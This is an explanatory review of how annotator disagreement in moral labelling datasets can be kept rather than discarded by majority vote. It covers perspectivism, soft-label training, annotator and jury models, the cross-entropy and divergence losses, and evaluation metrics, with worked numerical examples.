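# Keeping annotator disagreement in moral training data: soft labels, annotator models and jury learning

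## How moral labels are made and what majority vote discards

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples, called items, that people called annotators have already labeled. In a moral task, an item is usually a short text or a description of an act, and its label is a judgment such as "wrong" or "acceptable". Annotators often disagree, and researchers usually keep only the label that most of them chose. Since about 2015, a growing number of researchers have argued for keeping the other labels too, and have built models that learn from them. Their argument is especially strong for moral questions, because nobody can check the majority's label against a measurement or a later diagnosis.

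### From many answers to one

Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose the items, write guidelines for the annotators, fix the list of permitted labels and recruit the annotators. The annotators may be experts, but because annotation is expensive, they are increasingly members of the public working through a crowdsourcing platform, where each person labels only some of the items and the researchers have little control over who takes part. Several annotators label each item independently. The researchers then merge each item's labels into one, a step called aggregation. They take a majority vote if the labels are categories or an average if they are numbers, and use some rule to break ties.

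The merged labels form what is called a gold standard. Researchers train the model on one part of it and score the model's predictions against another, so dissenting judgments that aggregation removes are missing from both the training and the test. A model that always reproduced the majority's answer would get a perfect score, and nobody could tell from the score that any annotator had disagreed.

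Teams can also remove disagreement by training annotators more thoroughly or having them discuss disputed items until they agree. But majority voting after the fact is the fastest and cheapest method, and according to *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023), it is also the most common. Majority voting is reasonable if the annotators in the minority have made mistakes. When an item has a correct label and annotators sometimes get it wrong, the judgment of many people will usually be better than the judgment of one, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

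Suppose 100 annotators judge whether an act is wrong. Seventy belong to group A and thirty to group B. In group A, 30% call the act wrong, compared with 90% in group B.

| | Annotators | "Wrong" | "Acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| Group B | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 52 |

Majority vote records "acceptable", the same entry it would record if all 100 annotators had found the act acceptable. It discards the 48 opposing judgments, so the dataset doesn't show that 27 of the 30 people in group B disagree with the recorded answer.

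The recorded answer also depends heavily on recruitment. If group B had supplied 40 of the 100 annotators, with opinions in both groups unchanged, 54 people would have said "wrong" and the label would have flipped. The majority changes once group B makes up more than a third of the pool. Most projects also ask far fewer than 100 people about each item. If a project drew five annotators at random from the original pool, the majority would say "wrong" about 46% of the time, so the label would depend nearly as much on who was drawn as on anyone's moral views.

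The numbers are invented, but wide disagreement is common in real data. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five annotators. When the ratings were reduced to "toxic" or "not toxic", annotators disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues cite a crowdsourcing study of emotion recognition in which annotators, on average, agreed with the majority less than half the time. Even among 13 experts who diagnosed 427 radiological images, none agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases. These results show that a majority label can be a poor record of what the annotators thought, although only the toxicity study comes close to measuring moral judgment.

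### Two routes to majority rule

Gordon and colleagues argue that a classifier can reproduce the majority's view even if its developer stores every label separately. On their account, aggregating labels is one cause, but training itself can also favour the largest group when no labels have been merged.

A loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the labels, and training adjusts the model to make it as small as possible. Suppose the developer keeps all 100 labels from the example as separate entries and trains a model that sees the item's text but not who judged it, so it must give the same output for every entry. If the loss counts mistakes, the output "acceptable" gives a loss of 48 and "wrong" gives a loss of 52, so the model minimizes its loss by giving the majority's answer.

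Many classifiers train on a smoother loss called cross-entropy, which penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to the label the annotator chose. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of exactly 0.48, so the output does preserve the division of opinion. But 0.48 is 18 percentage points from group A's view and 42 from group B's, so the model still describes the larger group much better than the smaller one. If the developer then converts the probability into a verdict using the usual cut-off of 0.5, the verdict is "acceptable" again.

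Ordinary test scores do not show any of this. Gordon and colleagues cite a comment-toxicity task in which a classifier scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When the evaluation properly accounted for annotators outside the majority, the score fell to 0.73. A model that gives one answer per item cannot recover all of that drop, because no single answer can match people who contradict each other.

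### The assumption of one hidden truth

Majority vote treats all annotators as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979) improved on this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* by estimating how often each observer made errors in patient records, even though the patients' true responses were unavailable. They treated the true answer as a hidden quantity and estimated it together with the error rates. Their method uses provisional error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for each patient, uses those probabilities to improve the error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

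Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, set out the model for labelled text. Write π(k) for the share of items whose true label is k, and θⱼ(k, y) for the probability that annotator j answers y when the truth is k. For an item with observed labels y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability that the true label is k is proportional to

π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Their worked example has two categories. Category 1 covers 20% of items and category 2 covers 80%. Two annotators choose category 1 and one chooses category 2. If the truth were category 1, the three would give those answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.10. If it were category 2, the probabilities would be 0.40, 0.30 and 0.80. The products are 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for category 2. Rescaling them to sum to one gives category 2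 a probability of 89%. The minority answer is the more probable one because category 2 is much more common and because the two annotators who chose category 1 fairly often do so when the truth is category 2.

Like majority vote, the hidden-truth model assumes that each item has one correct label, though it is not a form of majority rule. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) observes that models of this family attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than to ambiguity in the item. If the two groups in the example diverged in the same way over many items, the model might well classify members of group B as biased annotators who say "wrong" too readily, and it would then give their answers less weight.

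This is sensible for a patient's record, since the patient either had the symptom or did not. Using it for a moral question requires assuming that there is a single right answer and that patterns of agreement among annotators are good evidence of what it is. Many philosophers would accept the first assumption. The second is much harder to defend, because a whole community can agree on a moral mistake, and the model's only evidence is the annotators' answers.

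### Perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between annotators can be information worth keeping, and not only error. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) made an early case for it by listing seven "myths" of human annotation. The first two were that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. The evidence came mostly from medical sentences. One sentence stated that patients with renal failure who had received gadolinium agents showed signs of a certain disease, and annotators split over whether it expressed a cause or a side effect. Most experts could not make the distinction either. The amount of disagreement also measured how clear a sentence was. Annotators agreed completely about a sentence that plainly called antibiotics a treatment for typhus, but disagreed about one that mentioned both without clearly linking them.

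Aroyo and Welty classed workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with anyone else. Telling careless labels from sincere disagreement remains a problem for everyone who keeps individual labels. Moral conflict also differs from disagreement caused by vague sentences, because the two groups in the example may understand the act in the same way and still judge it differently.

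Basile calls a task subjective when the judgment depends on the person judging as well as the thing judged, as with offensive language, and he holds that in such cases all the annotators' opinions are correct. Applied to morality, this would be a form of relativism, which few critics of majority vote need to accept. Someone who believes that only one of two groups is right about an act, but doesn't know which, has enough reason to keep both sets of labels.

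His practical proposals do not depend on the stronger thesis. He recommends that researchers always publish a dataset's individual labels, and that they test models of highly subjective phenomena against unmerged labels. To support these proposals, he simulated a task with 1,000 items and ten annotators from two backgrounds, varying how often annotators made mistakes and how often their labels depended on background. With merged labels, a classifier's accuracy became a less reliable guide to the task's difficulty as the influence of background grew. When he trained and tested a separate classifier for each annotator, accuracy followed difficulty much more closely. The simulation shows that a score computed on merged labels mixes the effects of mistakes and differences of outlook. It cannot prove that the two are distinct in real data, because he built that distinction into it.

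The name "perspectivism" comes from Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in an earlier and longer version of the paper that Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published in 2023. Both versions extend the argument from subjective tasks to supposedly objective ones such as medical diagnosis. Both also distinguish weak perspectivism, the view that researchers should collect and publish individual labels, from strong perspectivism, the view that they should use those labels to train and evaluate models. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) makes roughly the same distinction. So does *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026), which adds that the dominant practice is still to merge labels.

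Researchers use the term "weak perspectivism" differently, however. For Basile and colleagues, a weak perspectivist collects many labels but may then reduce them to one by a vote. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines the weak form by the belief that a correct answer exists, so it counts Dawid and Skene's method as an example. A dataset described as "weakly perspectivist" may therefore have kept or discarded the minority's labels.

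In the example, the weak form would publish all 100 labels, but a developer could still train a model on the single label "acceptable". The strong form would use all 100 labels in training. The easiest way to do this, as Basile and colleagues describe it, is to repeat the item once for each label, giving 48 copies marked "wrong" and 52 marked "acceptable". If the model sees only the text, minimizing the loss on these copies still leads it to the majority label, so this simple version of strong perspectivism does not by itself avoid majority rule.

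Three methods use annotator disagreement in different ways. Soft labels replace the single answer with the share of annotators who chose each answer, here 48% and 52%, and the model learns to predict those shares. Annotator models predict how a particular annotator would label an item that he or she has never seen. Jury learning predicts the votes of chosen annotators on a new item and combines them into a verdict.

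Each of these methods still requires the deployer, the person or organisation that chooses the cut-off and the jury seats, to settle what majority vote settles by default. A soft label of 48% "wrong" yields the verdict "acceptable" if the cut-off is 50%, and "wrong" if it is 40%. A jury with equal numbers of seats for groups A and B would, on average, divide 60 to 40 in favour of "wrong", even though none of the 100 annotators has changed their mind. This raises the question of whether these methods free moral judgments from majority rule or merely transfer authority over them from the majority to the deployer. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers "explicit control of how majorities are formed", and they claim it is progress provided that the control belongs to "a well-intentioned actor".

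## Collecting labels and deciding which disagreements to keep

A research team exercises this kind of authority long before a deployer sets a cut-off or fills a jury seat, when it decides whom to ask, what to ask them and which answers to throw out. Keeping every label does not avoid these decisions. Some disagreement comes from inattention or confusion, and a model trained on all of it would learn people's mistakes along with their convictions.

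### Four causes of disagreement

The 100 annotators who split 48 to 52 may have disagreed for several reasons. Some may have clicked the wrong button. Others may have pictured a different act, perhaps because the text didn't say whether the person affected had consented. The instructions may not have made clear whether "wrong" meant immoral or merely against the rules. Some annotators may also have disagreed about the morality of the act itself. Only this last cause is moral disagreement, but all four appear in the dataset the same way, as labels that differ from the others.

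Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement by whether they arise in the data, the task or the annotator. Unclear text is a data problem and unclear instructions are a task problem, while carelessness and moral conviction both come from the annotator. Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic variation, which a model can learn because it recurs, from random variation, which it can't. This distinction mostly separates conviction from carelessness, since a person who thinks lying is always wrong will label it that way consistently. But carelessness can also be systematic, as when an annotator picks the first option every time to get paid sooner.

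A single disagreement can also have more than one kind of cause. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe an experiment in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description, while others judged whether the same outfit broke a dress code based on that description. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the relevant features, probably because they were thinking of the consequences for the wearer. The change in wording had brought a moral consideration into what looked like a factual task. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* accordingly describes a continuum between disagreement that better design could remove and disagreement that it could not, with many items containing both.

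### Separating the causes statistically

A researcher can rarely say which cause produced a particular label, but may be able to estimate how much each one contributes across many items. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method from psychology and survey research, which treat a response as a true value plus error. In their model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on four quantities:

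- μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, the reading of the item that annotators share, plus annotator i's own stable departure from it
- βⱼ, the difficulty of the item for everyone
- ρᵢ, the annotator's steady habits across items, such as strictness
- σᵢⱼₜ, the noise of the moment, such as tiredness

Careless error appears mainly in σ, unclear text in β and moral difference in δ. Unclear instructions have no term of their own. If every annotator receives the same instructions, their effect is mixed into the other terms, so a researcher has to vary the wording to detect it.

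Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 items from a dataset about logical inference. Four annotators had decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later the same four people judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were, so the researchers could define an error in two ways. When an error meant departing from the consensus, errors varied more across items than across annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale), and the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. When an error meant rejecting one's own earlier label, errors varied far more across annotators (1.19) than across items (0.05), and ambiguity slightly lowered the odds of an error. Annotators tended to stand by their readings of ambiguous items even when others disagreed.

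Chew and colleagues conclude that this task fits individual truths better than a single truth, though they call their result evidence, not proof. The evidence is fairly thin, partly because the study had only four annotators from which to estimate how much annotators vary. The researchers also derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotation patterns, so some of its link with departures from consensus is built in. In a further analysis, certain pairs of annotators accepted each other's labels unusually often, but four of the 16 pairs were annotators judging their own work. Chew and colleagues point out that even a real pattern of alliances might come from shared training or a shared shortcut.

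With moral labels, the model also can't distinguish an annotator's strict morality from a habit that distorts her answers. The first would belong to δ and the second to ρ, but either could lead her to say "wrong" more readily than others across hundreds of items, and her labels would look the same. Statistical analysis can separate stable differences from unstable ones, but it can't identify which stable differences are mistakes.

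### How often annotators contradict themselves

Researchers must ask the same person the same question twice to separate stable from unstable answers, and they seldom do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with their own earlier answers.

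They then ran the test themselves, asking crowdworkers in the United States to label 50 items for each of four tasks and to label the same items again two weeks later. The tasks concerned offensive language, sentiment, logical inference and whether an expression refers to something. The 16 people who finished both rounds repeated their earlier answer 74.2% of the time. The figure for offensive language, the task nearest to moral judgment, was 74.4%. The most consistent annotator repeated 81.5% of their answers.

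Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people probably contradict themselves less often on ordinary items. But perspectivists most want individual labels for contested items. On these items, two different people disagreed 33.3% of the time, while one person labelling the same item on two occasions gave different answers 25.8% of the time. If all annotators had been equally unsure in the same way, the two figures would have matched. The gap of 7.5 percentage points is therefore a rough measure of stable difference between people, and it is much smaller than the total disagreement. None of the tasks involved judging whether an act was wrong, and moral convictions may well be steadier than judgments of sentiment.

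Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two measures together to diagnose items. An item should be subjective if people disagree with one another but are consistent over time, and ambiguous or difficult if they are also inconsistent. To check this, two trained researchers read and classified the items. They agreed poorly, with scores between 0.02 and 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their final classifications also did not explain the annotators' agreement or consistency, so the diagnosis is plausible but remains unvalidated.

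Self-contradiction can also hide a real moral difference. Suppose that the 30% and 90% in the shared example are settled views, and that every annotator has the same chance of giving the opposite answer by accident. If people contradict themselves a quarter of the time, that chance is about 15%. Group A would then appear to say "wrong" 36% of the time and group B 78%, which shrinks the gap from 60 points to 42. The overall share would move by less than one point, so someone looking only at the total wouldn't notice.

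### Asking for a view or setting a standard

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that researchers should decide in advance whether they want disagreement. They distinguish descriptive annotation, in which researchers ask annotators for their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which researchers ask annotators to apply a written standard, whatever the annotators think of it.

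Their experiment shows how much the choice matters. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

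| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed written standard | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group agreed no more than the first, which suggests that people given a brief definition fall back on their own views. A dataset made this way is awkward to use because its labels don't apply one standard consistently, and nobody told the annotators to give their own opinions.

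Labels that record annotators' own views resemble a detailed survey. They show which items divide people and, with enough annotators, what kinds of people take each side. But disagreement is no longer a sign of poor work, so the usual agreement scores can't measure quality. Researchers must also say whose views they are surveying and recruit accordingly. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that gathered toxicity labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 examples.

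A written standard suits an organisation that already has a rule to enforce. A social media company, for example, needs a model that follows its content policy, and surveying opinion about the policy would not produce one. Disagreement also helps with quality control, because it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Röttger and colleagues add that a written standard makes the belief behind the labels visible, so outsiders can challenge it. But someone has to choose that belief. If the guidelines in the shared example declared the act wrong, nearly all 100 annotators might label it "wrong", including most of the 52 who find it acceptable. Their agreement would show that they can follow the rule, but it would not be evidence that the rule is right.

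A team could combine the two approaches by defining the act and the meaning of "wrong" in writing, which would reduce disagreement about the text and the instructions, and then asking annotators for their own verdicts. For any part that relies on written rules, it would help to know which rule each annotator applied, but according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators usually don't record this. Such a record could also be misleading, because annotators may choose the label first and then look for a rule to support it.

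### Objections to perspectivist assumptions

Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism but think that its practitioners take too much for granted. They argue that researchers still have to say whether the question has a correct answer, whose perspectives should settle it and whether all perspectives count equally, even though collecting everyone's view can look neutral. A team that doesn't state these choices still makes them, and others cannot easily contest them.

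The limits of acceptable disagreement also tend to go unstated. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which annotators may reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". "Cat" is clearly wrong, but on a disputed moral question, people on one side may consider the other side's answer just as unacceptable. A team that permits both answers has therefore taken a position of its own.

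They also object to the assumption that demographic groups explain most disagreement. In one hate-speech study they cite, gender, age, education and sexual orientation each predicted annotators' disagreement poorly on its own. In another, race mattered, but so did people's use of social media and whether they considered toxic content a problem. Groups A and B in the shared example are unrealistically tidy. A real team would first have to find the characteristic that divides its annotators, and may not have asked them about it.

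### How many labels each item needs

Most datasets contain too few labels per item to show how opinion is divided. If a share p of a large population would call an act wrong, and n randomly chosen people judge it, the observed share will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. With p = 0.48 and five annotators, the standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52/5), or about 0.22, so observed shares of 20%, 40% and 60% would all be ordinary.

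The table assumes a large population divided in the same way as the shared example.

| Annotators per item | Standard error | Chance that the majority says "wrong" | Chance of nobody from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 47% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 46% | 17% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 42% | about 0.01% |
| 101 | 0.05 | 34% | practically zero |

Because opinion is almost evenly split, the majority label settles slowly as annotators are added, and with 101 annotators it still comes out "wrong" about a third of the time. The last column matters more for a team that wants to preserve a minority view. With five annotators per item, about one item in six would have no label from group B. Storing individual labels cannot recover group B's views on those items, because nobody from the group was asked.

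Estimating each group's share separately takes more people. To reduce both standard errors to 0.10, a team would need 21 annotators from group A and 9 from group B for every item. Group B needs fewer because its members agree more. On a fixed budget, going from five labels per item to 30 means covering one sixth as many items. A model can ease this trade-off by pooling each annotator's labels across many items, but only if each person has labelled enough of them.

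### What moral datasets contain

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus is a large dataset that keeps each annotator's labels. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports that 23 trained annotators worked on 35,108 tweets about seven topics. Most tweets have three or four labels, and none has more than eight. The annotators marked which moral foundations each tweet expressed. These come from a psychological theory that divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each paired with a vice such as harm or betrayal. Agreement was low to moderate, and lowest for authority, loyalty and purity.

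The way the work was divided among annotators limits what their disagreement can teach us. A small number of them labelled most of the tweets. When Ren and colleagues linked annotators who had both labelled at least 500 of the same tweets, the network split into separate clusters. If annotators in one cluster mark "purity" more often than those in another, they may have a different moral outlook, or they may just have been given different tweets.

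The corpus also doesn't record whether its annotators approved of what they labelled. Someone who distrusts appeals to loyalty can still recognise one in a tweet. Researchers can test a moral dataset by asking whether two people with opposite convictions could honestly give the same label. If they could, the label describes the text rather than giving a moral judgement of an act. Disagreement about such labels may still be indirect evidence of differences in moral outlook, because people notice what they care about.

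Two other collections raise the same issue. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had 1,079 people rate which of 19 basic values were expressed in 5,211 social media posts, with a median of six raters per post (*Whose Values?*, 2026). The annotators of a post about how not all disabilities are visible all agreed that it expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) used the original crowd labels from a collection of 9,324 arguments, which 39 annotators had matched to values. One annotator connected the argument that a multi-party system would bring in new ideas with universalism, and another connected it with achievement and personal security. We can't tell from these labels what either annotator thinks of multi-party systems.

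The Moral Foundations Subjective Corpus also covers the moral content of posts, drawn from Reddit. Two other datasets come closer to judgments of conduct. Scruples uses an online forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Crowdworkers for Social Chemistry wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations and labelled the moral judgments in those rules. A tally of votes is enough to calculate a soft label, but training an annotator model also requires a record of which labels came from the same person.

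### What to record, and what it costs annotators

At a minimum, every label in a dataset needs a permanent ID for the annotator who gave it. Chew and colleagues recommend repeated judgments and overlapping assignments, so that researchers can separate differences between people from differences between items. Fleisig and colleagues add that teams should report how they selected annotators, how many items each one labelled and how they filtered the results. They also suggest an "unsure" option and space for comments, which would let annotators report an unclear item instead of guessing.

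Teams often record much less than this. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets about the quality of arguments. Only 24 included individual labels, and 45 reported nothing about the annotators' characteristics. Education appeared in 25 and age in 18, but political views appeared in only three and religion in one. Political views and religion are obvious candidates for what divides people on moral questions.

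Personal details such as age, gender and religion are also among the most sensitive facts to collect. In a pool of 23 annotators, these three together could easily identify someone, and the dataset would then expose that person's judgments on thousands of moral questions. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between detail and privacy. They also warn that repeatedly asking minority groups for their views can burden them, especially if the resulting system serves those groups no better. Their suggestions include methods that learn from less data and arrangements that let communities keep ownership of the data they provide.

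As ordinary precautions, Abercrombie and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board, warned participants about offensive material before asking for consent, collected personal data anonymously and paid people who left early. Consent is harder to define when a team plans to build annotator models. A person who agrees to label 50 posts has not obviously agreed to let a model predict their moral judgments on any number of others, so the consent form should mention this use.

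Pay limits how many ratings a team can collect. Epstein and colleagues paid $15 an hour, and participants took about an hour to rate 30 posts, or about 50 cents per rating. The ratings they kept therefore cost about $16,000 in wages. Thirty ratings for each of their 5,211 posts would have cost about $78,000. Saving money on wages can damage the labels, since Xu and Jurgens link poor working conditions to less consistent annotation. Paying only for labels that match the majority also gives annotators a reason to hide unusual views.

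### Removing a label as an error

Every team has to remove some labels, but the test it uses to find bad ones can also remove a moral minority. Suppose groups A and B differ in the same way across many items. Members of group B would match the majority label only 10% of the time, compared with 70% for group A. If the team dropped everyone who disagreed with the majority on more than half the items, it would lose all of group B. Agreement between pairs of annotators would rise from 50% to 57%, which the team could report as an improvement, but the share of annotators saying "wrong" would fall from 48% to 30%.

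Romberg and colleagues found three datasets whose creators had excluded annotators for being inconsistent with the others. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which machine learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise, and attribute part of the problem to the word "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If that annotator knows more about the subject than the others do, the average may reflect the others' prejudice.

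Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators agree with themselves instead. This would keep a consistent member of group B, but a strict filter has its own bias towards people who have no doubts, because someone who is torn about a hard case may sincerely answer "wrong" one week and "acceptable" the next. A threshold of 85% self-agreement would have excluded every annotator in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues.

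Another option is to include control items whose answers the team considers beyond dispute. If those items are moral, the team has decided in advance which moral views disqualify an annotator. Attention checks mostly avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the material. Epstein and colleagues removed 153 of the 1,276 people who began their survey, either for failing two such checks or for not finishing. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but they miss people who read carefully and misunderstand the question.

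No filter can reliably separate error from dissent, so it matters whether others can undo the filtering. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that teams publish their reasons for discarding data. A team could also leave the suspect labels in the dataset and flag them, so that someone else could restore group B.

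## Training on soft labels

After deciding which labels to keep, a team can turn each item's labels into a soft label and train a model to predict it. In the shared example, the target is 0.48 for "wrong" and 0.52 for "acceptable".

### Why the loss is lowest at the observed share

Write p(c) for the share of annotators who chose answer c, and q(c) for the probability that the model gives to c. The cross-entropy loss on one item is

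L = −Σ p(c) × log q(c)

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. If q is the model's probability for "wrong" in the shared example, then

L = −0.48 log q − 0.52 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.48/q + 0.52/(1 − q). It is negative when q is below 0.48, zero at 0.48 and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly the observed share. The same holds for any number of answers, because cross-entropy is the entropy of the annotators' answers plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed and predicted shares. The entropy measures how divided the annotators are, and the model can't change it. The KL divergence is zero when the predicted shares equal the observed ones and positive otherwise.

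Training on the majority label uses the same formula with the share for "wrong" set to zero. The loss becomes −log(1 − q), which keeps falling as q approaches zero.

| Model's probability for "wrong" | Loss on the soft label | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.692 | 0.654 |
| 0.30 | 0.763 | 0.357 |
| 0.05 | 1.465 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 2.216 | 0.010 |

If a model changed its prediction from 0.48 to 0.01, its loss on the majority label would fall nearly to zero, but its loss on the soft label would more than triple.

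With only a few annotators per item, each soft label is a rough estimate. Training with cross-entropy still works fairly well because the average loss across many similar items is lowest when the model predicts their average soft label, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) converts annotators' labels into probabilities with the softmax function instead of using the plain shares. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each number and rescales the results to sum to one. Applied to the counts 48 and 52, it would give "wrong" a target of 0.018, which is close to using the majority label alone. Applied to the shares 0.48 and 0.52, it would give 0.49, but it would also turn a unanimous vote into a split of 73 to 27. A developer who wants the model to learn how opinion is divided should divide each count by the total.

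### Variants of the loss

Repeating an item once for each of its labels leads to the same optimum as training on its soft label. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* that averaging the cross-entropy losses of the separate labels is mathematically equivalent to training on the soft label. The two methods can still produce different models, because repetition presents one label at a time, while a soft label presents the whole distribution at once.

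Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Black & White*, kept the hard label, meaning the single answer, and added the soft label as a second task. In a network of this kind, shared layers read the text and feed two outputs. If q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs' probabilities for "wrong" in the shared example, the combined loss is

L = −log(1 − q₁) − 0.48 log q₂ − 0.52 log(1 − q₂)

Training pushes q₁ towards zero and q₂ towards 0.48, and both outputs depend on the same shared layers. Xu and Jurgens describe the aim as making the model less overconfident about ambiguous items. Predicting the soft label is an auxiliary task here, meant to improve the prediction of the single answer. Anyone who wants to know how opinion is divided has to use the second output, as Kurniawan and colleagues did when they tested a similar design.

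Other losses compare the two distributions directly. KL divergence differs from cross-entropy only by the entropy of the soft labels, which is constant, so training with either is equivalent. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, and stays finite even when the model gives no probability to an answer that somebody chose. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares.

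All of these losses are lowest at 0.48 if the target is 0.48, but they can behave differently when the targets are noisy. Averaged over many similar items, Manhattan distance is lowest at the median of the observed shares, while cross-entropy is lowest at their mean. If 48% of the population would say "wrong" and three annotators judge each item, the median observed share is one in three, so a model trained with Manhattan distance would learn 0.33. With five annotators it would learn 0.40. Using Manhattan distance would therefore restore some of the bias towards the majority that soft labels were meant to remove.

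### Scoring a predicted share

Ordinary accuracy measures only whether the model's most likely answer matches the majority label. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) criticized most papers proposing new ways to learn from disagreement for still testing their models this way. Several other measures compare the model's full distribution over labels with the annotators' distribution, and the same model can score quite differently on them.

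Suppose a model predicts that 30% of annotators will call the act wrong, when 48% did. The prediction matches group A's view and misses group B's entirely. The Manhattan distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2, is 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36. Kurniawan and colleagues propose soft accuracy, which measures the overlap between the two distributions by adding up the smaller of the predicted and observed shares for each answer. Here it is 0.30 + 0.52 = 0.82. On items with one answer per annotator, soft accuracy always equals one minus half the Manhattan distance. A JSD-based score, reversed so that 1 is perfect, is 0.975 for the same prediction. Kurniawan and colleagues proved that this score is never lower than soft accuracy, and they warn that it can make poor predictions look nearly perfect.

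Soft micro F1 extends soft accuracy to tasks in which annotators may choose several labels, as when one text expresses both care and fairness. Its formula is

soft micro F1 = 2 × Σ min(p, q) / Σ (p + q)

where both sums run over every item and every label. If 60% of annotators mark care and 40% mark fairness, and the model predicts 50% and 60%, the score is 2 × (0.5 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.86.

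Kurniawan and colleagues tested whether soft micro F1 matches human judgment, using real requests for legal help that lawyers had sorted into areas of law. Eighteen lawyers made about 1,200 pairwise comparisons of the outputs of different training methods, and the researchers turned their choices into a score for each method. For methods applied to RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, soft micro F1 correlated strongly with the lawyers' scores (0.80), but ordinary F1, which ignores disagreement, did almost as well (0.79). For methods applied to the larger LLaMA 3, soft micro F1's correlation with the scores was 0.34 and could easily have arisen by chance. Soft micro F1 is easier to interpret than the alternatives, but this experiment only modestly supports the claim that it tracks what experts consider a good prediction.

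### What the experiments found

Early evidence for soft labels came from image classification. Peterson and colleagues (2019) trained a vision model on probabilities derived from crowd votes and found that it did better on unseen images. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues extended the result to several other tasks in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*. One image in their data was officially a deer, but 33 people called it a dog, 13 a deer and 4 a horse. The majority label would have been wrong, but a soft label based on the vote shares would have given the right answer 26%. Nobody can look up the right answer to a moral question this way, so the image results don't show whether a soft label brings a model closer to moral truth.

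A later survey by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) found that soft labels beat both majority labels and expert answers on datasets with many judgments per item from good annotators. On other datasets, models trained on soft labels combined with a single answer usually predicted the accepted answer best. Xu and Jurgens note that the survey mostly covered objective tasks and explicitly set subjectivity aside.

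Kurniawan and colleagues also tested subjective tasks. They used six measures to compare 14 training methods on six datasets, which included hate speech, misogyny and about 18,000 texts labelled for moral sentiment. Soft labels and repeated labels each clearly outperformed majority labels in 68 of the 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Eight of the ten exceptions for soft labels involved measures based only on the most likely answer.

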